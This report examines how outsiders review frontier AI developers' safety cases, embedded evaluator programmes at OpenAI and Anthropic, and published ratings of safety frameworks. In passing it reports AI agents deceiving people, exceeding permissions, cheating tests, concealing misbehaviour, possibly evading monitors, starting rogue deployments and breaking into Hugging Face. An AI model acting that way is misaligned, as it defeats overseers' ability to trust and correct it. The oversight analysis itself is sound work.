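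In the same method, reviewers weigh evidence by estimating how much more likely a result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model without stealth abilities would fail a stealth test 95% of the time, but a model with them might still fail 60% of the time because the testers used poor prompts. A failure is then only about 1.6 times as likely if the model lacks the abilities, so it is weak evidence that the model lacks them. Two of the reviewers tried this and found it useful for examining the evidence, but they could not use the results directly.

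The reviewers' most basic complaint was that Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". Its researchers had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms count. The reviewers replied that until society agrees, a developer has to specify what its own safety case covers. They defined severe harm themselves as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

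The reviewers also couldn't tell whether Google had used the case when deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as research. If it was only research, the gaps matter less for safety, but outsiders can learn little from it about how Google made the decision. "Internal deployment" could mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google's about 185,000 employees. Google DeepMind also hadn't specified whether the case covered the model alone or the model with tools and long-term memory.

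The case also would not stay valid for long, because it depends on the model lacking certain abilities and developers are trying to improve some of them, such as situational awareness, which makes a model more useful. The reviewers wanted Google DeepMind to specify which observations would make it stop relying on the case.

The reviewers most strongly criticised the claim that scheming requires exceptional stealth. Google DeepMind reasoned that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are extremely good at avoiding detection, so an AI under similar oversight would need the same skill. It labelled the support for this premise "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no formal threat model or worked examples in the paper, only a short passage about companies' past success in preventing sabotage by employees, which they called an intuitive analogy.

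They also offered two counterexamples in which ordinary checks failed to stop a bad change, so no stealth was needed. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

These examples weaken the premise, but less than the reviewers suggest. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Google DeepMind could also reply that the CrowdStrike outage did not "significantly harm humanity", the phrase its researchers used elsewhere to describe severe harm. The two sides can't settle whether the counterexample works until they agree on what "severe" means.

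The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and for releasing its tests. They did not conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. Their paper is dated April 2026, too late to affect the original decision to use the model.

The reviewers of the Gemini case had limited contact with Google, which also affected what they could find. When METR thought something was missing from Anthropic's reports, it could ask, and a private answer sometimes resolved the problem. The Gemini reviewers could only record that something was missing from the published paper. Google may have a detailed threat model in its files, so some of their criticisms might apply to the paper but not to the company's reasoning.

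### An assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR made this assessment itself rather than reviewing a developer's argument.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the unedited chain of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company before writing the public one.

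METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to keep it running if a company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected this conclusion to become less reassuring within months as models improved.

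That conclusion is compatible with METR's agreement that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, though it sounds more alarming. A small rogue deployment need not lead to a catastrophe if the company can find and stop it.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at stealth and strategic judgement. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

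METR's assessment included agents that ignore limits in order to finish a task, which can do serious damage without any plan to cause a disaster. Anthropic's August argument concentrated on deliberate harm by misaligned models. thezvi criticises that focus because most of the harm in the failures at OpenAI that summer was incidental.

The assessment doesn't identify which of the four companies had the weakest protections, because METR avoided inviting comparisons between them. It is therefore useful for understanding the leading developers as a group, but not much help in deciding whether to trust a particular one.

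### How much does the reviewers' agreement show?

The table covers four reviews that each examined a company's own argument.

| Argument reviewed | Reviewers' view of the conclusion | Main weakness in the reasoning | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4 pilot | Agreed | Hidden reasoning might not need to appear in writing | Report revised; supported changes to training |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 sabotage | Agreed | Model might recognise tests; little evidence about the limits of its abilities | Report revised |
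| Anthropic, automated research | Agreed, because of outside evidence | Survey could not support "very low" | Correction to the survey result expected |
| Google DeepMind, scheming | No verdict on whether the model was dangerous | "Severe harm" undefined; central premise an analogy | None known |

All three reviews found significant gaps in the argument, but none overturned its conclusion. Still, METR's agreement in all three is weak evidence that developers usually get the answer right. Even if METR rejected half the arguments it reviewed, it would accept three in a row one time in eight. The reviews also involved the same company and reviewer, and two concerned the same model.

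METR's agreement also depended partly on evidence that was available only after release. METR wrote in March that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Its agreement therefore doesn't show that it would have approved the launch in February.

In the automated research review, METR would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information if it hadn't had the outside evidence. If the answers had been inadequate, it would have classed some issues as "critical", its label for flaws that make it significantly disagree with a conclusion. An independent judge in that position might have delayed the release without rejecting it outright.

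A lack of known incidents is also reassuring only if someone is looking for them. In its 2025 pilot review, METR advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, so that a claim to have found nothing concerning would be more convincing. thezvi points out that Anthropic noticed the three break-ins it disclosed in July 2026 only when events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review. METR's advice was good, but METR itself relied on the uneventful release of Opus 4.6, which is weaker evidence if incidents can go unnoticed.

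All four reviews came after the models were in use. Outsiders can work earlier. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, and for the Frontier Risk Report it studied companies' most capable internal models. But testing a model is different from judging whether the developer's whole argument is good enough.

The sample probably makes developers look better than they are. Anthropic invited METR to review its work, and Google DeepMind chose to publish a detailed case. A company with a poor argument has less reason to do either. In the Frontier Risk Report, any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment, partly because it needs good relationships with the companies.

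However, the number of criticisms is a bad way to compare companies. Reviewers could find 17 minor issues in Anthropic's draft because Anthropic had written out its reasoning in detail. If a company publishes only one sentence saying its model is safe, a reviewer will find fewer specific mistakes, even though the public has much less reason to believe the claim.

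## What may outside assessors see, publish and stop?

Outside assessors can find mistakes only in what a company lets them see. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began showing them far more, including unreleased models and records of their training. Most can publish their conclusions, though the company can remove some of the evidence. None can stop a training run or a release.

### How a contract changes a finding

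Suppose the company that made the invented chat model asks an outsider to check its trial with novices. If she sees only a summary, she may never learn that the novices had the model for a single afternoon. She could learn this from the full records, but if the company can cut non-public information from her report, readers may learn that she has doubts without learning why. If she finishes a month after the release, her doubts can affect only the next decision. The company also chose her, perhaps from several candidates, and she may want it to invite her back.

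OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of the company's older contracts. Assessors needed written approval before publishing anything, and results from unreleased models were confidential. The contracts were also confidential, which made it hard for assessors to tell readers what limits they had worked under. OpenAI said it reviewed publications to protect confidential information and check the facts.

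METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard non-disclosure agreement. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the report only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR (2026) told readers not to treat the test as "robust formal oversight".

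METR's other problem was access, which better publishing terms would not have solved. Sol cheated on tests and concealed misbehaviour, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI was catching and reporting such incidents. But if a later model seemed to misbehave less, it might have improved or it might have learned to avoid the monitors. METR wrote that an ordinary test before release can't show which is true, because that requires deep access to the company's systems. The same doubt later came up about Astra.

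Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, points out that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. An outsider who has access only to the model can't check those procedures.

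### The September promises

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that the evaluators would get "employee-like access" to internal systems.

That phrase is vague, since a new recruit and a head of research are both employees. More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations soon signed a more specific open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It says evaluators should have the same access as the senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations with colleagues. It also says the developer should not own the evaluators or give them other significant business, and should bring in several organisations and let them publish their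 disagreements.

The signatories also want evaluators to be able to speak directly to the board. Companies could redact reports only for a limited time and for a few reasons, such as customers' privacy or public safety. Evaluators would need protection from retaliation, including continued funding after an unflattering report. The signatories recommend standardising and enforcing such conditions, and cite as an example AEF-1, the forum's standard for the terms of outside evaluations. METR adopted it early, in its report on four companies' internal agents.

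These conditions are demanding, but the letter's signatories do not ask for the power to block a release. They want the evaluator's findings to reach the board and the public, who may then pressure the company.

OpenAI published its own principles four days after the letter. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that companies would get time to fix findings before publication and could request redactions. A delay makes sense for a security hole, because publishing it early would help attackers. It is harder to justify when the finding is that a safety case doesn't support its conclusion. That finding is no use to attackers, but it might matter a great deal to people deciding whether to trust the model.

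### Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four outside organisations: Transluce, Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, had already described its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks at OpenAI to study its tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without properly doing the task. They are judging how good the tests are, a narrower question than whether a model is safe.

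Transluce can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI otherwise uses only internally, and read their unedited chains of thought. It can also read selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and safety case documents. It has to ask OpenAI for anything more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so refusing at least has some downside for OpenAI.

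OpenAI pays Transluce no fee, though it covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. Each member of the team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Those are ordinary grounds for vetting people who will see trade secrets, but a company could also use them to keep out a known critic.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use.

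The second restriction is more worrying. If Transluce found a serious problem in a model like the one behind OpenAI's September pause, it could not tell the public while the model remained internal.

Transluce could, however, tell the Safety and Security Committee, which receives its complete findings and to which it can take complaints about access or redactions directly. This may be the most useful term in the agreement, because the committee has obtained delays to models before but depends heavily on management for information. Transluce gives it a source that doesn't report to management. The committee could still ignore the findings, and if they concerned an internal model, the public might never know.

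### Four claims for Apollo to test

Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six people would work inside OpenAI for four months. If they all work full time, that is 24 person-months, compared with roughly four for the outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case, though Apollo's task is also larger.

Apollo's subject is subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment or controls, or those of a later model. OpenAI's announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four claims for Apollo to test:

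1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model were reasoning about subversion, someone could detect it.

For the first stage, OpenAI is providing training data, selected mid-training versions of models, records of changes to the training process, and behaviour that monitors flagged. Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining three claims.

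The fourth claim affects how much weight the second and third deserve. Suppose a model attempted subversion three times during internal use. If monitors had a 90% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, they would miss all three only once in a thousand cases. If the chance were 30%, they would miss all three about a third of the time. A clean record is therefore good evidence that a model did not attempt subversion only if the monitors catch most attempts, so it helps that the same team is studying both the record and the monitors.

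Apollo's contract is stricter about what OpenAI employees say. Apollo can publish information from conversations with them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

This rule is reasonable, because an engineer may misremember a detail or know only part of what happened, and a formal confirmation makes the company answerable for the claim. But sometimes an employee's account is the only evidence, particularly if the company failed to record the problem.

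Employees also need OpenAI's approval to speak freely with the assessors. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if someone not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Assessors can ask to speak to people outside the list, but that doesn't help an employee who wants to raise a concern without the company knowing. OpenAI has also dismissed researchers after they had contact with METR, which gives staff a reason to be careful.

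Apollo got the right to explain its conditions and limitations in public, which it calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. This is a large improvement on the older contracts, whose terms were secret.

### METR and Goodfire at OpenAI

METR's work at OpenAI covers one training run, the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR will look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed, and it chooses what to investigate within that run. It can experiment on versions of the model saved during training and read records of what the monitors flagged. The two organisations also have a preliminary agreement for a separate test of the monitors.

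Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, study what happens inside a model as it computes, and will use that to monitor and debug training. Their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although they will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

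Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, and its refusal is some evidence that it values its independence. But a company whose job is to help the developer fix problems is poorly placed to tell the public whether the developer has fixed enough of them.

### Did Altman keep his promise?

Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks these conversations matter because "they tell you what you're missing". None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

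Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, replied that the assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Both points are reasonable, although the AI Evaluator Forum had published its conditions two months earlier.

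Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI started the programme voluntarily, and he thinks the assessors are credible and their questions valuable. But he concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord, in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. He worries that OpenAI is quietly replacing Altman's stronger promise with this weaker one.

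The critics are right that this access falls short of the promise. An employee who could speak only to approved colleagues, and had to ask before reading anything outside one project, would not have normal access. It is less clear whether OpenAI has abandoned the promise, because these are pilots, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

### METR inside Anthropic

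Anthropic has come closer to keeping its pledge. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

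The company compares this to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. METR has similar access but less power, because a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only advise Anthropic and publish.

Anthropic gave up any right to veto publication. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the company can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

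The first big report to follow was much more heavily redacted than that description suggests. In November METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers got METR's main conclusions about risk but not most of the reasons for them. The assessment may have had separate terms from those in the October announcement.

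Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how AI accelerates research could help competitors accelerate theirs. But a company would also have commercial reasons to hide such an account, and an outsider can't easily tell the two motives apart.

The redactions matter more because much of the hidden evidence was ambiguous. METR reported that this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain. When METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey in May, any reader could follow its objections. If the redacted evidence had a similar weakness, readers would have to rely on METR's judgement of it.

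METR could at least disclose which findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The report still raised concern, according to NPR, about how close companies are to AI that builds better AI on its own, and people in the field responded by calling for regulation.

So Anthropic has largely delivered on access for one organisation, but less convincingly on publication. It also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, cautions in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that access isn't enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

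### Who pays, and who chooses?

Some critics of Anthropic's arrangement, citing the auditing industry's record, worry about conflicts of interest and want stronger government regulation. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not pay METR. METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, and gets its money from individuals, charities and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

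Apollo Research, by contrast, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay, and it generally asks its clients for the market rate. It refuses pay that depends on the result and excludes employees with a financial interest in the company under assessment. OpenAI also offers to compensate all its outside assessors, because it wants the field to have stable funding.

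Even a fee that doesn't depend on a single result can influence an assessor who hopes for more work. Unpaid assessors can be influenced too, because they still need access. METR left some unflattering claims out of its Frontier Risk Report partly for that reason. Transluce takes no fee, but the details of its larger assessment in 2027 are not settled, so it has something to lose from a harsh report this winter.

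A better protection would be to let somebody other than management choose the assessor. Anthropic does this for external reviews of its risk reports, which are separate from METR's work in Anthropic's offices. It consults the board about the choice and needs the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval.

Anthropic also has strict conflict-of-interest rules for these reviews. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and anyone above them may not have a financial interest in the company. The people involved can't be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic. The policy rules out teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

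Anthropic's publishing terms are generous too. Reviewers see a nearly complete report, with material removed only where the law requires it or where Anthropic would otherwise lose legal rights. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review. Anthropic also asks them to judge whether its redactions were reasonable and whether any redacted material affects their disagreements with the company.

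The weakness of this arrangement is that, unless the Trust requests a review, one is compulsory only for a heavily redacted report on a model past the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic itself judges whether a model has crossed that threshold, and that judgement can be uncertain, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6.

A review can also arrive after the decision. Suppose Anthropic publishes a report and sends it to the board 30 days after the date the report covers, then sends it to reviewers a week later. If the reviewers take their full 30 days, their comments arrive 67 days after the date the report covers.

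### An assessor without a veto

There are arguments for starting without a veto. In June METR supported testing how outside evaluation would work without the friction of formal oversight. A company may also show more to someone who can't block its product, and an assessor who shares responsibility for a release may become reluctant to criticise it later.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these arrangements "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on decisions. None of the terms below requires a company to wait for the assessor's findings or to follow them.

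| Arrangement | What the assessor can see | What it can publish | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | The model, its unedited reasoning and OpenAI's answers to questions | A report that OpenAI had to approve | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, tests, transcripts and safety case documents | Results on released models, with redactions | No, but a board committee that can delay releases gets the full findings |
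| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models and training records; approved staff | Two reports, with redactions; staff statements only if confirmed | No |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions and records of one large training run | Findings, with redactions under OpenAI's September principles | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some of what it learns; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | No |
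| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what internal risk assessors see | Its own reports, with redactions but no company veto | No |
| External review of an Anthropic risk report | A nearly complete report | Anything that isn't confidential | No |

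## What do published ratings of the frameworks measure?

Few outsiders get the kind of access that METR or Transluce has. The rest rely mainly on what the companies publish, and two nonprofits turn that material into scores. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) grades companies' safety practices, and its highest grade in July 2026 was a C+. SaferAI scores the frameworks as percentages, and the highest score in its December 2025 evaluation was 34%. Both ratings mostly measure what a company has promised and disclosed, so a company with a good score could still release a dangerous model.

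*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading the frameworks from A to F on each of seven criteria, but it doesn't grade any company. SaferAI later objected that a criterion as broad as "robustness" doesn't specify what a company would have to do to satisfy it.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. It covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators include whether outsiders test a model before release, how models score on safety benchmarks, and whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

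FLI's staff collected public documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June. They also sent the companies 35 questions, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven experts then each graded the companies in the domains closest to their own field, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. FLI averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get each company's overall score, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

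| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability | Overall, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C- | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D |
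| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | Not rated |

OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and one passage in FLI's report still gives it a C+.

OpenAI scored highest for risk assessment, at 2.54, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. FLI credits OpenAI's broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. But the panel found large gaps even among the leaders. None of the nine companies had run a trial measuring how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, like the trial with novices in the invented example. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

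The governance grade covers a company's legal structure and whistleblower protections. FLI covers the power to stop a release in a separate domain, safety frameworks. Anthropic got a B- in that domain, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The reviewers objected that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. They also couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

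In the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the best score in every domain. The top three companies have kept their order since then, while Meta has risen from sixth to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. xAI didn't answer the latest survey, so part of its fall may reflect missing information.

Anthropic's unchanged C+ is more surprising, because in February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause. One reviewer wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and FLI's first recommendation to Anthropic is to reverse the decision. Anthropic still got the highest grade for its framework, which may be fair, since the panel also credited it for detailed thresholds and external reviews of its risk reports. But a reader who saw only the overall grade wouldn't learn that Anthropic had dropped its best-known commitment.

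### SaferAI's percentages

SaferAI, based in France, scored twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It adapted its 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it, reducing risks, and governance.

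A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 25% if it partially addresses it, 50% if it makes a decent attempt with important gaps, and 100% if it could hardly do better. The raters can also give 10%, 75% or 90%.

| Company | Total | Setting a risk tolerance | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 7% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 38% |
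| Meta | 21% | 22% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 7% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 3% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 9% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 3% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 3% | 7% |

These scores are somewhat dated. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced, and FLI notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati technology company that came third.

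Anthropic's 7% for setting a risk tolerance shows how SaferAI builds up a total:

1. Anthropic got 25% for describing in words the most risk it would accept. It got 0% for attaching probabilities to that description, and 0% for giving a full numerical limit that combines probability and severity. These three criteria count equally, so the average is about 8%.
2. It got 0% for the process of choosing the limit, which includes consulting the public or regulators. The definition counts for 80% of the risk tolerance score and the process for 20%, which brings the 8% down to 7%.
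3. Risk tolerance counts for 35% of the group on risk analysis. The other 65% covers matters such as capability thresholds, where Anthropic got 29%. The score for the group is therefore 0.35 × 7 + 0.65 × 29, or about 21%.
4. Anthropic scored 26%, 41% and 49% in the other three groups. The average of all four is 34%.

So the 34% measures how close Anthropic's framework comes to SaferAI's ideal, not how much of the danger Anthropic has dealt with.

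The calculation also shows that one important omission lowers the total only slightly. If Anthropic had stated a complete numerical limit for every risk, its total would have risen only from 34% to about 41%. A company could in principle score 93% without defining how much risk it accepts.

All twelve companies scored poorly on risk tolerance, with Meta the highest at 22%. None stated a limit that combined the probability of harm with its severity. Google DeepMind got 10% for seeking outside guidance on its limits, because it mentioned research and industry forums, and the other companies got zero.

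The results on independent oversight are more mixed. Only Anthropic scored well for having an executive risk officer, and SaferAI couldn't tell whether that officer was supposed to make decisions or challenge them. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each got 90% for a board committee that oversees risk. Seven companies got zero for internal audit. G42 got 90% for external audit, and Anthropic got 75% for its procedural reviews.

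A company that copied the best provision on every criterion from its competitors would score 54% overall and 75% on governance. SaferAI suggests that governance is mostly a problem of adoption, since banks and airlines already have risk officers and auditors. Measuring the risk of an AI model, by contrast, may require methods nobody has invented yet. This distinction seems right, and it makes the poor governance scores harder to excuse than the poor measurement scores.

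### Do the two systems agree?

Both systems rate Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and rank them in almost the same order. The exception is that SaferAI places Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while FLI places Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta.

SaferAI explains that Meta's framework describes threats in more detail than Google DeepMind's and makes clearer commitments to monitor models after release. Google DeepMind's framework uses more phrases like "if deemed necessary". Google DeepMind tends to score higher in ratings that also count safety research and reports on individual models.

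The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two systems aren't independent. For its domain on frameworks, FLI uses SaferAI's list of indicators and evidence that SaferAI provided, though FLI's own panel does the grading.

Their governance scores differ more. SaferAI puts xAI slightly ahead of Meta and Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, while FLI ranks them in the opposite order. One reason is that xAI's framework promises to protect whistleblowers, which earned it 75% from SaferAI on that criterion, while Google DeepMind's framework doesn't mention the subject. FLI also looks at a company's structure, its policies outside the framework and how it has treated its staff, so the two systems' "governance" scores don't measure the same thing.

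### How much depends on the raters?

SaferAI's weights determine which company ranks first. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point because of its governance score, which counts for 25% of the total. OpenAI would lead if governance counted for less than about 19%, and neither weight is obviously wrong.

The choice of standard affects the scores even more. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies against 42 practices that the UK government had listed in 2023, and the best company met 82% of them. SaferAI's best score is less than half of that, but SaferAI deliberately chose an aspirational standard and counts only what is in the frameworks, so the lower score doesn't show that companies have become worse.

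Even SaferAI's own scoring criteria have changed. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reproduces the scores from SaferAI's July 2025 round. In that round, OpenAI got 90% for describing its risk thresholds in words, but the same framework got 50% in the later evaluation. The July round required a company to define thresholds for "most" risks, while the later one required them for "all" risks.

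OpenAI's score rose on another criterion, justifying the risks it leaves out. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) shows it at 10%, and the later evaluation shows it at 50%. OpenAI's total was 33% both times, so the changes cancelled out. xAI's score for risk tolerance fell from 57% to 13%, but xAI had also revised its framework, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from the revision and how much from the raters.

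Readers can at least check SaferAI's work, because it published a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores. FLI publishes selected comments from its experts but keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far they disagreed. In a panel this small, one expert's grade can change a company's overall grade. If five experts graded a domain and one had given OpenAI a B instead of a C, OpenAI's overall grade would have been a C+.

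Several of the experts are also public critics of the companies. The Future of Life Institute quotes one of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as warning that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Another, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework in February. Their criticisms may well be right, but the grades would be easier to trust if the institute published the range of the experts' grades as well as the average.

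FLI's overall grade also combines different concerns. The latest edition added an indicator on military use. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, points out that the company with the best grade faces questions about whether its technology helped target a girls' school in Iran. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that military use alone doesn't show that a model is unsafe. People who care mainly about catastrophic risk will learn more from the separate grade for existential safety, where no company scored above a D+.

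### Good documents and dangerous models

SaferAI acknowledges that it checks whether a commitment exists, not whether it is a good one. A company that announced it would accept a 50% chance per year of killing a million people, and set similar limits for every other risk, could get full marks on all three criteria for defining a risk tolerance. It would get at least 80% for risk tolerance as a whole, where Anthropic got 7%. Regulators and customers couldn't tell from the score that the limit was outrageous, but publishing the limit would still be useful because they could read it themselves.

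A company may also fail to do what it promised. xAI committed in its framework to share test results, then released its model Grok 4 without the usual safety report. A rating can instead be too low, because a careful company may publish very little. FLI admits that it has trouble distinguishing poor transparency from poor safety, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

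Tests of models sometimes give different results from ratings of frameworks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get four models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reported that the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, but that it broke those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. SaferAI had given Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same score, 40%, for their promised safeguards against misuse. The comparison is imperfect because the frameworks were older than the models, but it suggests that similar promises can lead to very different protection.

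Nor could a rater have discovered from Anthropic's framework that its filters were off on the contractor platforms.

Ratings also come late. FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and published in July, after the companies had released the models it was grading. That same month, models from OpenAI, which had the best score for risk assessment, broke into Hugging Face. The panel had noticed a related weakness, because OpenAI had told FLI that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. FLI recommended that the company assess the risks of internal use earlier. The written comments were therefore more useful than the grade, though they couldn't have delayed anything.

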